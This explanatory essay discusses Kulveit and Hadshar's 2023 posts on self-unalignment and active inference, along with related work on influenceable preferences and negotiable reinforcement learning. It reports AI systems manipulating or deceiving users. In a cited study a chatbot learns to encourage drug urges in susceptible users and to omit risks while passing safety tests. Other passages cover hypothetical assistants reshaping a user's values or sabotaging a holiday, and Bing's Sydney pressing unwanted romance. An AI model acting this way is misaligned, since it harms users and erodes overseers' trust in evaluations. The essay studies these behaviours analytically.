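# Jan Kulveit's April 2023 posts on self-unalignment and active inference

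## The two posts and the ideas they draw on

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. In April 2023, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar published two essays on it, four days apart, on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's informal theory appears. The first, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It argues that a model that learns only to predict text stops being a pure predictor once its outputs affect what it later learns from. The second, *The self-unalignment problem*, concerns the people AI systems are meant to serve. People want things that conflict, so "do what the human wants" has no clear meaning until somebody specifies which wants count, and how.

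The active inference essay appeared on LessWrong on 10 April and the self-unalignment essay on 14 April. Some copies of the first are dated 11 April, when the authors linked to it from the Effective Altruism Forum. Both essays end with a note that the ideas are mostly Kulveit's and that Hadshar did most of the writing. For the active inference essay, Kulveit also led GPT-4 through the argument with a chain of prompts until it produced a mostly coherent version, and he and Hadshar used the transcript in drafting. He later reworked some of the material into a workshop paper, *Bridging Predictive Minds*.

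Kulveit came to alignment from physics, where he studied phase transitions, networks and complex systems, according to his LessWrong profile. He was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In June 2022 he and Tomáš Gavenčiak launched the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at the Center for Theoretical Studies, a small interdisciplinary institute of Charles University in Prague. Most alignment work considers one boundary at a time, such as the one between an AI and its developer or between a company and a government. The group studies how alignment problems at different boundaries interact. Its founding announcement included an early sketch of the divided person at the centre of the self-unalignment essay.

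### Language models as simulators

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main phase of training, developers feed the model existing text, and at each point the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure checks which token came next and computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. Researchers call the method self-supervised because the correct answers are already in the text and nobody has to label it.

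The model writes by repeating the same step. Software draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model predict again. This loop doesn't run in this basic form of training, where the model predicts text that already exists and its guesses don't affect what comes next.

Before 2020, alignment theorists had mostly thought about agents, which pursue goals. They had also considered "genies", which carry out commands, and "oracles", which answer questions truthfully. In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus argued, in the LessWrong essay "Simulators", that GPT-3 and its relatives are instead simulators, systems that continue a text by modelling the processes that produce such text. The characters who appear in the output are "simulacra", and it is they who have goals. A model can write both sides of a quarrel between a smuggler and a customs officer without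 sharing either character's goal. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. A student who fails an exam obeys those laws, but we attribute the failure to the student, not to physics.

Some readers saw grounds for hope in this. According to the classic argument for AI danger, an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. Janus pointed out that next-token training gives a model no such reason. Training scores each prediction against a fixed text, not by the prediction's consequences, so making the world easier to predict would not improve a model's score. Such a system might be powerful without scheming, and its users could steer it by choosing the text it continues.

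In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked what it would take to use such a system safely. They saw significant opportunities in careful conditioning, which means giving the model a context whose most likely continuation is useful, but also potentially fatal problems. Most people who discussed the idea saw the danger that a harmless simulator can simulate a harmful character. Alexander (2023) made that point in *Janus' simulators*, when he explained the essay to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

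Kulveit had a different complaint, which he described in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He said that people had begun to base safety ideas on the simulator picture as though it were a stable fact about the systems, when in his view it holds only as long as the model does not learn from its own effects. He also thought that alignment researchers were reinventing neuroscience concepts under new names.

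### Predictive processing and active inference

In predictive processing, the neuroscience theory the posts draw on, signals in perception run mainly from the brain's internal model down toward the senses. The older picture has them running up from the senses, so that light strikes the eye and the brain processes the signal layer by layer into something abstract like "a laptop". According to predictive processing, the brain has a generative model, which can predict its own inputs, and uses it to constantly predict the signal from each receptor. The prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual signal, travels back up, and the brain learns by adjusting the model to reduce these errors.

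Kulveit and Hadshar say they can find no deep conceptual difference between a simulator, such as a language model, and the generative model in active inference. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* they match the terms used for each, so the next token corresponds to a sensory input and the training loss to prediction error.

Active inference extends the theory to action. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit gives the example of a cup of tea. If I believe that I will be holding a cup in a few seconds, but I feel that my hand is empty, there is an error. I could remove it by giving up the belief, or by picking up the cup so that the world matches the prediction. The brain gets from belief to movement by a kind of inference, working out where my muscles are most likely to be given that I will be holding the cup. Higher layers settle the rough course of the arm, and lower ones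 settle how far each muscle fibre should contract. The theory's bold claim is that the same equations, and much the same neural machinery, cover both changing the belief and acting to make it true.

The usual mathematical statement uses a quantity called variational free energy, F:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the system observes, and s is the hidden state of the world that caused the observation. The generative model p assigns probabilities to states and observations, and q(s) is the system's current belief about the state. The term p(s|o) is the belief the system should hold after observing o, by Bayes' rule. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current belief is from that ideal one. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two agree. The last term, −ln p(o), is called surprise, and it is large when the observation is improbable under the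 model.

Some invented numbers show the division of labour. Say the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "cup in hand". A hand that holds the cup feels warmth 95 percent of the time, and an empty hand 5 percent. My hand feels no warmth. Under the model that observation had a probability of 0.14, so the surprise is 1.97. If I go on believing at 90 percent that I have the cup, the divergence term adds 0.74 and F comes to about 2.70. Perception can repair the belief: q falls to 32 percent, the first term drops to zero, and F falls to 1.97. There it sticks, because no amount of rethinking changes what the hand felt. Reaching out does. Once I feel warmth, an observation to which the model gave 0.86, the surprise is only 0.15, and when the belief has caught up F is 0.15 as well. So perception lowers the first term, and action can lower the second by changing o. (A real planner has to choose before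 it feels anything, so the full theory scores actions by the observations they are expected to bring.)

Another way to reduce the surprise is to change p itself, so that empty hands become expected. This is slow learning, and it is also what next-token training does. The loss on a token is the surprise term −ln p(o), and training reduces it by changing the model while the text stays the same.

Filan questioned whether belief and action are so alike, since a belief that fails to match the world is supposed to change, whereas a desire that fails to match is supposed to change the world. He also asked why someone who wants to see their hand around a cup shouldn't just look at a photograph of it. Kulveit replied that a still picture would not fool the system, because it would clash with everything else the brain predicts, though a good enough illusion can. In the rubber hand experiments, researchers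 hide a person's real hand and touch it in time with a visible rubber one, and people start to react to the rubber hand as their own. Kulveit granted that sensing and acting differ fundamentally, but he placed the difference at the edge of the body. A muscle that could not contract would be a sensor of its own position. If it can close the gap between its actual contraction and the one the brain predicts, it becomes an organ of action, while the machinery further in can stay much the same.

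I think that's a fair answer to where the difference lies, but it doesn't explain why anyone reaches for the cup when dropping the expectation would be easier.

The theory's answer is the fixed prior, a prediction that experience does not revise. Kulveit said that without one, an active inference system would explore a little and then make its surroundings more predictable, which would not get it food. His standard example is body temperature. Evolution has fixed the brain's prediction of the signals from the body's temperature sensors. When the body cools, the brain cannot learn to expect the cold, so the prediction error persists until the person acts. In terms of the formula, the prior prevents p from changing, so only changing o can reduce the error. A fixed prior therefore works like a goal, although formally it is a belief.

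Evolution only needs to fix a few such predictions. A child with a fixed prediction of being warm learns over the years that people wear a sweater outside at ten degrees, and the learned expectation "I will have a sweater on" starts to steer behaviour too. Kulveit thinks this explains a good deal of wishful thinking, since people should have trouble telling expectations from wishes if the same mechanism produces both.

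Kulveit is more confident in some of these ideas than in others. He told Filan in 2024 that predictive processing, as an account of perception, was "fairly non-controversial" among neuroscientists, but that active inference was more disputed. He was unsure about the most ambitious version, in which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others extend the free energy principle to all living things, and he compared the state of the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s. Years earlier, he had put his confidence at 0.95 for predictive processing in the narrow sense and 0.6 for active inference as a basic design mechanism of the brain.

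A critic in that earlier discussion objected that active inference as a whole predicts little about behaviour, because it comes in many versions and at least one of them can perfectly reproduce ordinary goal-directed planning. The objection has force against active inference as a theory of the brain, but it matters less for the essay on language models, which suggests that readers who dislike the terminology simply think of a feedback loop between a model and the world.

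### The 2018 post behind both essays

That discussion took place under *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, which Kulveit posted in December 2018. He offered the post as his best guess about how human motivation works and warned that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. He said he trusted the research questions at the end more than the model at the beginning.

The model adds many fixed priors to the predictive brain. Something like a subprogram tracks a variable, predicts the desirable value, and signals an error when the real value falls short. The variable can be as simple as hunger or as complicated as social status, which takes a lot of computation to track. These subprograms share one body, so they compete. Some may have enough computing power to model the others, and then their interaction starts to look like a game between players. Kulveit called them sub-agents.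 In a 2022 comment under the announcement of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, he said they were basically what Friston calls fixed priors.

If the model is roughly right, it raises two difficulties for alignment. Many proposals have an AI learn a person's values from behaviour, which requires separating what the person wants from what the person believes. In a predictive mind, the two are hard to separate. Kulveit's example is someone whose predictive model strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who acts to bring them about because that keeps prediction error low. An AI that inferred this person's goals from their actions would conclude that they wanted to fail.

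The 2018 post describes the second difficulty under the heading "No clear self-alignment". Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent by a utility function, a single scale that ranks outcomes. Kulveit thought this might suit the sub-agents better than the whole person. For example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating. If their joint results are treated as the choices of one agent, the sequence generally fits no sensible set of preferences. People are most consistent when one sub-agent is in charge or when several manage to bargain, and least consistent when very different sub-agents are involved. Someone who trades shares at steady prices may still exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates from one day to the next.

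An AI that asks such a person what they want can also influence the answer by carefully wording its questions to favor one sub-agent over another. Kulveit warned that the results could be quite arbitrary.

The critic accepted the broad conclusion but disputed the argument for it. He argued, in effect, that people can be collections of agents whether or not brains run on prediction error, and that this would be good news, since aligning an AI with several agents is not too hard once there is a reasonable way to divide the benefits fairly. Kulveit's later work concedes the first point with little loss. The self-unalignment essay keeps the divided mind but drops the neuroscience, and its parts may be sub-agents in one head or people in a company. The second point is much of what the essay disputes, and it repeats the worry from 2018 that the balance between the parts may shift when an AI gives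 all of them more computing power.

The active inference essay draws on the other half, the predictive machinery. To explain how one simulator can produce many characters, Kulveit and Hadshar repeat, almost word for word, a 2018 remark that other people are the most important part of the human environment and that human minds probably spend much of their time simulating other minds.

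## The self-unalignment problem: aligning AI with people whose wants conflict

The usual picture of alignment has two boxes joined by an arrow. One box is the AI, system A, and the other is the person or people it should serve, system H. The arrow is the relation that must hold for A to do "what H wants". Kulveit and Hadshar point out that nobody has settled what this relation is. Some researchers want an AI that accepts correction, some want one that keeps learning a person's preferences by working with them, and some want one that infers the preferences from behaviour. Because alignment is a relation, what it means depends on H as well as on A.

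So they ask whether alignment is reflexive. A relation is reflexive if everything has that relation to itself, as with "is the same age as" but not "is older than". They are asking whether the human side, H, is aligned with itself, under whatever a given proposal means by "aligned". They think the answer for most proposals is no or unclear.

If H fails the test because of how H behaves, an AI that acted exactly as H does would fail it too. An AI that passes must therefore overrule H somewhere, and whoever makes the proposal should be able to say where it does so.

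### A divided evening

Kulveit and Hadshar describe H as having parts, p1 to pn, that want different things and may or may not behave like agents. The parts share one model of the world, and an aggregation mechanism, Σ, turns their wants into action. Σ might be a vote in a committee, or one impulse overriding the rest in a person. "What H wants" could mean what Σ produces, what the individual parts want, or what a Pareto-optimal Σ would produce. A Pareto-optimal Σ never produces an outcome when another available one would be better for some part and worse for none.

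An invented example, which is not in the post, shows how far apart these can be. H has three parts and a free evening, and each part scores the options:

| Evening | Career | Friendship | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work late | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| See friends | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Walk with a friend | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

Suppose career is the loudest part of H, and Σ, the process that combines the parts' wishes, lets the loudest part win. Then H works late. If we ask the parts separately instead, each of the three wants a different evening. Pareto optimality doesn't help us choose, because all three evenings are Pareto optimal. Each is one part's favourite, so switching to another would make that part worse off.

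The walk has the highest total score. But adding the scores is only right if a point of career is worth the same as a point of health, and nothing in H determines how much each is worth relative to the other. If career's scores count triple, working late wins 30 to 28.

The reflexivity test is whether H is aligned with itself. If alignment means serving the parts, H fails, since two of its three parts get nothing from the evening. If it means doing whatever Σ puts out, H passes no matter how much its parts conflict, because Σ's output counts as what H wants and is also what H does.

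This is a gap in the post's argument. A designer who takes people's decisions at face value can accept that people have conflicting wants and still say they are aligned with themselves in the only sense that counts. To persuade this designer, the objection has to rest on something other than a failure of reflexivity, such as the fact that an AI may change the H whose decisions it follows.

### Three targets and what goes wrong with each

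Kulveit and Hadshar sort existing proposals by how they deal, usually implicitly, with inner conflict. Some aim at the output of Σ, which the post calls alignment at the boundary of H. One objection is that human aggregation represents the parts badly, as voting does, so the AI will neglect some of them. The designer can dismiss this objection because it depends on judging H's decisions by the standard of the parts. A second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a capable learner will work out the parts behind the decisions and how they combine, and may then find that changing them is the easiest way to win approval.

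"The self-unalignment problem" gives the example of an assistant that you ask to make you more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art compete with work for your attention, and if you stopped caring about them, you would probably get more done, at least for a while. The assistant may understand that this isn't what you "really want", but it does what you asked.

In the invented example, such an assistant would silence the parts of H that care about friendship and health. H would then work late every night and pass every version of the test, because no part would be left to disagree. So self-alignment can't be the goal, at least not on its own. Kulveit made a similar point about cults in the 2024 interview with Filan. The members approve of what they do, and their preferences, if written down, would match what the cult wants. Something has still gone wrong, and he thinks we lack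 good mathematics for saying what.

The designer could also reply that an AI that really followed H's decisions would ask before changing H, and H would say no. That helps with the crude cases, but not much with gradual ones, where nobody ever asks. It also brings back Kulveit's worry from 2018 that an AI can favour one part of a person by how it words its questions.

Other proposals bypass Σ and serve the parts directly. The AI might learn what each part wants and replace H's clumsy aggregation with a better bargain, or make every change that helps some part and hurts none. These approaches conflict with H's own way of deciding. For example, you ask your assistant to find a nice holiday for you and your partner. It simulates years of your inner dialogue and concludes that you only stay with him because you are afraid of living alone, and that you would leave if you thought about it long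 enough. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight. This is just as disturbing if the AI is right about the relationship as if it is wrong.

The remaining approach is to train a large model to represent all of H at once, including the parts, Σ and the world model. According to the post, this is roughly what happens in language models, and also what happens if you ignore the problem. It is often unclear what should happen next. Kulveit and Hadshar assume that the AI would give every component more computing power, but there is no reason to expect the components to grow in proportion. Some values are harder to compute than others, and what the model learns first may depend on what is easy to represent. If promotions are easier to model than friendship, career's scores may end up counting triple even though nobody chose that. The outcome could then depend more on the training dynamics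 than on what H originally wanted.

### When the AI can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, expresses the worry about altering H mathematically. Micah Carroll linked to it in a comment under the post and described it as a formalisation of some of the ways in which humans are not self-aligned.

The standard model of a decision-making AI, the Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a second kind of state, θ, for the person's state of mind, which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's action a affects both the world s and the person:

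T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

"Maximise reward" is an incomplete instruction when a person's reward function can change, because it doesn't specify which reward function to use. When no policy is best under every reward function (θ) the person could come to have, the paper calls the situation normatively ambiguous.

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further showing at +100. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly add up a user's engagement as it happens, so each step counts as the user rates it at the time. By that measure, the AI's total is 0 after two showings and +100 after three. With any horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

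Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will work to keep him one. Using initial preferences can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one, and keeps encouraging him anyway. Using final preferences would be worse, since the AI could do anything to Bob as long as he approved afterwards. "The self-unalignment problem" likens this to the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

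"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives, one of which covers Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and finds that each either invites bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. Making the AI short-sighted doesn't solve this, because clickbait earns its reward in a single step. Perhaps most awkwardly for anyone who hopes for a purely technical fix, the influence in the paper's example of Bob can look desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same, so the mathematics alone can't always determine whether influence is good.

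Their own cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. It then excludes any of these policies if another is better for some version and worse for none. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always satisfies the criterion, so it would often recommend inaction. That's slightly unfair, since the second condition excludes inaction whenever some policy is better for one version of the person and worse for none. But the criterion would still often lead to inaction, because a part of the person that already gets what it wants can block any policy that makes it worse off. If H in the invented example is going to work late anyway, neither seeing friends nor taking the walk passes, because both are worse for career.

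This model also differs from the post's, in which the parts of a person conflict at the same time. Bob has one set of preferences at a time, so his conflict is between his earlier and later selves.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues later tested part of the worry in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Although the model was already safety-trained, it learned to encourage them within a few rounds. When only 2 percent of users rewarded this, the model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encourage their urges, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Mixing safety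 data into the training barely reduced the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

This is decent evidence for the post's claim that a learner will find out what drives people's approval, but weaker evidence that it will change what people want. Other language models played the users, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. In the setting that came closest to changing what users wanted, they were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that they went ahead and rated it better afterwards. The researchers call that setup unrealistic.

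Kanwal and Tran try to bring back the parts. They describe a person as having layers of preference, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity up to values, and they would forbid an AI policy if the conflict between layers, summed over time, exceeds a limit:

Σ_t γ^t D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε

Σ is an ordinary sum, D measures how strongly the layers disagree at time t, γ can discount distant conflict, and ε is the limit. The productivity assistant would easily satisfy this constraint, since a person who no longer cares about friends has less to be conflicted about. A second constraint requires that the person endorse the outcome at the end, but a cult member would do that too. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which would be the only protection in cases like these.

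### The Sydney conversation

The post's real-life case is a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described in the *New York Times* a two-hour conversation with the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. Roose asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of us that we repress. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive, and listed things its shadow self might do, such as hacking and spreading misinformation. About an hour in, it said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When he said he was married, it replied that he didn't love his spouse.

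Most people took this as a plain case of misalignment. Kulveit and Hadshar ask what Sydney was supposed to be aligned with. On the surface, Roose presumably wanted to stay married, and he did. But he was also a reporter who arguably wanted a shocking story that other reporters would remember, and he got one. A clever reader could have guessed from his questions that he wanted such a story.

It is no easier to say what Microsoft wanted. "The self-unalignment problem" supposes that Microsoft's instructions were to avoid anything illegal or offensive, to be helpful to the user, and to be engaging. A declaration of love is engaging and isn't clearly offensive. "Helpful" is ambiguous, because it might mean doing whatever the user wants, as if Microsoft had rented the chatbot out, or doing what Microsoft would want done in response to that user. Different parts of Microsoft probably also wanted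 different things, such as attention, no bad press, or a higher share price. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he was glad the conversation was happening in the open, and also that the company might limit the length of chats.

In a comment on the post, Mazianni went further and argued that the AI was completely aligned and that Roose was the one who was self-unaligned. In Mazianni's account, Roose asked the AI to play along with the idea of repressed feelings and encouraged it when it did. The AI then applied the same idea to him, telling him that he didn't really love his wife.

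The transcript supports about half of this. Roose introduced the shadow self, told Sydney that everyone has one, and kept pressing after it begged him to stop. But he had apologised and moved on to lighter topics before Sydney began declaring its love, and he never asked for a love affair. He then tried to change the subject at least four times, suggesting movies and then programming languages, but Sydney brought both topics back to love. When he asked for search mode, it helped him choose a rake, then started declaring its love again. If those requests count as what Roose wanted, Sydney was not aligned with him.

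Kulveit and Hadshar claim that all of Sydney's behaviour counts as aligned under some definition of alignment and some way of settling the conflicts, not that Sydney was secretly clever and well behaved. That seems right, but it's a point about the word "aligned" and doesn't explain why Sydney did what it did. After the fact, you can find a want that fits almost any outcome. Roose's own, simpler guess was that his questions about dark fantasies may have made an unhinged reply more likely.

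### "Do what I said"

One alternative to aligning an AI with people's conflicting wants is to have it follow their instructions. In the comments on the post, a user called avturchin proposed that an AI should follow two rules, "do what I said" and "do not damage". People would define damage, using existing laws and experiments. Avturchin thought this would be much easier than defining what is good, because death, bodily harm and the destruction of civilisation are simple to describe.

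Matthew Opitz replied that concepts such as death, harm and destroying a civilisation stop being simple as the world gets stranger. People could disagree about whether uploading your mind to a computer is death, as they already do about whether some surgery is harm or improvement. American cities tore down whole neighbourhoods and streetcar lines to make room for the car, which you could call either destroying a civilisation or building one.

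Kulveit objected that the other rule, "do what I said", is roughly alignment with the output of Σ, so it has the same problems as that target. An AI needs a fairly complex model of what your words mean to carry out any non-trivial request. The words also conflict with each other. Almost any action risks some damage, so a strict reading of "do not damage" can mean "do nothing", and "helpful" and "harmless" make conflicting demands on a chatbot. Finally, a strong learner will work out what led you to say the words.

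His second point leads to the same problem as ParetoUD, where a rule strict enough to be safe permits very little. Avturchin answered that much depends on the situation, and that a household robot would probably have learned from a huge dataset which outcomes are good and bad in nearly every case. That may well be true of household robots, but his answer replaces the two simple rules with a model that has learned everything about people, including their conflicts.

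Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, wrote that humans are so far from being agents that maximise utility that researchers should first understand what it would mean to align an AI with a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. He admitted that this was an exaggeration, but he would still start with something closer to a rock than to such an agent. Bob, with his two states of mind, is about as simple a case as Kovarik could want, and it is still unclear what an AI should do for him.

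## Proposed solutions to self-unalignment, and whether the problem can wait

"The self-unalignment problem" lists the remedies that alignment researchers usually suggest and objects to each. It covers most of them in only a few lines, so the objections need some explanation.

### Wants about wants

People have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. Someone who works late every night may wish they cared less about work, and an AI could use that meta-preference to decide between career and friendship. Kulveit and Hadshar object that simple versions of this only move the conflict to the meta-preferences, since another part of the same person may wish to be more ambitious. You could keep adjusting the preferences and meta-preferences to each other until nothing changes. The result is a fixed point, a set of wants the person would leave as it is. But Kulveit and Hadshar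 expect people to have many fixed points, possibly infinitely many, and which one you reach depends on how you make the adjustments.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter who favours using meta-preferences, accepted this. Steiner argued that any method that gives a single answer must build in a bias somewhere, and that many of the fixed points are good. In Steiner's view, we only need a reasoning process that we can trust by our own standards, and it will lead us to an acceptable outcome.

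Kulveit replied that he worried less about the number of fixed points than about people starting a process they don't understand. He would expect a reasonable result from humans who sat in a box and deliberated for thousands of years, because we have some idea of how humans deliberate, but he would not trust a series of ever more powerful GPT models to deliberate for as long and decide how to train their successors. Steiner answered "Fair enough", and their positions are close. Steiner's plan depends on a trustworthy process, and Kulveit's point is that nobody knows how to build one out of language models.

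The post also lists human deliberation in a box as a possible remedy. Kulveit and Hadshar like the idea, but an AI that could run the box reliably, without distorting what happens inside, would already have to be well aligned. Micah Carroll, whose work on changeable preferences came up earlier, commented that meta-preferences looked more practical than long deliberation and might work for "most of the way". He expected them to hit the same conceptual limits eventually.

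### Bargains, votes and markets

Another proposed solution is to give every part of the person more computing power and let the parts bargain, which raises the earlier worry that the balance between them may not survive the change. In the 2024 interview with Filan, Kulveit compared this to asking whether the value of a board game position changes when both players get better. In chess it often does, because an extra pawn decides many more games between masters than between beginners. Similarly, the balance between career and friendship could shift even if the parts of the person that care about each got the same upgrade. Kulveit and Hadshar allow that a good enough specification of a self-improving bargaining process might solve everything, but they think that producing this specification is the hard core of the problem.

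One kind of bargain comes with a theorem. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked how two parties should share a machine when they disagree about facts as well as goals. They might be two countries with one powerful AI, or a couple with one household robot. He assumed that they want a Pareto optimal policy. If they have the same beliefs, an older result by the economist John Harsanyi applies, and the machine should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Critch proved that fixed weights are not enough in general when the beliefs differ. The machine has to judge each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs, and it has to change the weights as it goes:

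weight of player j ∝ w_j × P_j(observations so far | actions so far)

Here w_j is player j's starting weight, and P_j is the probability that player j gave to what the machine has since observed. Suppose two players each start with a weight of 0.5, and player 1 gives each observation a probability of 0.8 while player 2 gives it 0.2. After one observation the products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After two they are 0.32 and 0.02, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. The calculation follows Bayes' rule, but it changes the players' influence as well as the machine's beliefs, so player 2 loses influence for predicting badly, even if its goals are no worse than player 1's.

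Player 2 would agree to this in advance because it looks like a good bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Both would rather it gave the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights do as well for both of them, since the robot would always halve the cake if the weights were roughly equal and otherwise always give all of it to the same person. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes changing the weights as a kind of bet-settling, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell,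 2018) again presents the result as a more precise generalisation of Harsanyi's.

Kulveit and Hadshar are glad that somebody engaged with the problem, but they find this solution "somewhat cruel". A part of a person has limited computing power, which it can use to work out what it values or to model the world. A part with simple values has more left for modelling the world, so it predicts better and wins more of the bets. This is another way career could gain weight while friendship loses it.

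That worry fits some divided systems better than others. In the post's own toy model, the parts share one model of the world, and when beliefs are shared, Critch's weights never change. The cruelty appears when the parts predict separately, as people in a company do, or as the sub-agents in Kulveit's 2018 post might. Even then, Critch's players know each other's beliefs and accept the bet before the machine starts, whereas no part of a person has agreed to one. Critch also warns that Pareto optimality is not an adequate standard by itself, since a machine that serves player 1 and ignores player 2 is Pareto optimal. He leaves the starting weights to negotiation, where each side's position depends on what it could get by walking away, but the parts of a person that value friendship or career can't leave and get a machine of their own.

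Kulveit and Hadshar think social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, doesn't fully solve the problem either. It usually assumes a shared picture of the world. The work they know of also leaves out the fact that the parts have limited ability to think and that preferences change.

They expect markets to be part of the answer. In a market between parts, the natural currency is computation, so values that need little of it would get a larger share, and those that need more would come under pressure to become simpler. Traders can also collude, which is why working markets have regulators. Filan brought up a formal model of this kind, the bounded rational inductive agents of Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, in which small agents bid for control of the next action. Every bidder gets an allowance, so a value like friendship could still bid after losing a million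 times. But somebody has to set the allowances, which is much like choosing the weights. Kulveit objected that bidding is too limited a way for parts to interact, since people also talk to each other, make deals outside the market and sabotage themselves.

The remaining proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Kulveit and Hadshar say that it is "at least barking up the right tree", because it addresses the conflict directly, but they object that nobody has turned it into a training objective, a loss function or code. A year later, Kulveit told Filan that it was just not a solution and asked what the equations looked like, and Filan replied that there weren't any.

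### Can it wait?

Kulveit and Hadshar call it a "shell game" to leave self-unalignment for a later, smarter AI to solve. Researchers who do this assume that an aligned AI will know how to handle people's inner conflicts, but how to handle them is part of what "aligned" means. Kulveit and Hadshar trace the habit to Yudkowsky, who studied alignment for AI of any strength and left out almost every detail about the humans. His standard test was a machine that could copy a strawberry down to the cells. They reply that such machines will mostly come after weaker ones, which already have to deal with people who want conflicting things.

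Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied to this passage by quoting the "minimality principle", which says that the first very advanced AI should carry out the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from it while still stopping the AIs built just after it from destroying the world. An AI with such a narrow job wouldn't need a theory of what people really want. A commenter called simon strongly disagreed, arguing that the AI might not shut down in time, that everyone else would be furious, and that its makers would be tempted to switch it on again to protect themselves and end up as tyrants. He added that rivals who heard of the plan would speed up their own. Simon preferred a first AI that is properly aligned with humanity and otherwise as harmless as possible.

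Most of that argument is about politics, but it bears on the post. The narrow plan doesn't address whose wants count, and simon objects that the people it leaves out will raise the question themselves.

Kulveit has had a version of this dispute with Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher behind iterated amplification. In that scheme, a person works with several copies of an AI assistant on questions too hard for the person alone, and developers train a new assistant to imitate the whole team. The process then repeats with copies of the new assistant, in the hope that each round adds ability and keeps the person's values. In a February 2025 comment, Kulveit recalled that he and Christiano had talked about this many years earlier and seemed to disagree about self-unalignment. He thinks that amplifying an incoherent bundle of conflicting values can lead anywhere, including somewhere very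 bad. He told Filan much the same in 2024, and added that human-level AI assistants couldn't fix the problem for us because they would already represent some of our preferences more easily than others.

In the 2025 comment he compared this to one of Scott Alexander's worries. Alexander didn't want to play philosophy games with a clever moral philosopher, who might lead him step by step from his own values to the conclusion that angry seagulls should peck out his eyes. AIs will probably be better at this than any philosopher.

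Kulveit said in the comment that there was still no good answer, and that he trusted neither assuming the problem away nor handing it to future systems. But he conceded that existing AIs already extrapolate people's values a good deal, and that the results sometimes seemed to him "surprisingly sane". He wrote that we might get lucky, or that more of morality might converge than he thought. He added that the companies do not necessarily want to build AIs of this sort.

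Another commenter agreed that extrapolated values can end up anywhere and doubted that morality converges, but didn't think this mattered for human survival. If AIs follow instructions, we can tell them not to extrapolate our values to a point where we get tortured or killed. On this view, the problem is mainly a reason to reject plans like coherent extrapolated volition.

That reply is hard to fault for extinction, as long as its assumption holds, because nearly every part of nearly every person wants to stay alive and there is little conflict to settle. It is much less convincing for the productivity assistant, which did what its user told it to do.

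### The rules developers write

Developers have to give their models some guidance in the meantime. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and revised it in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

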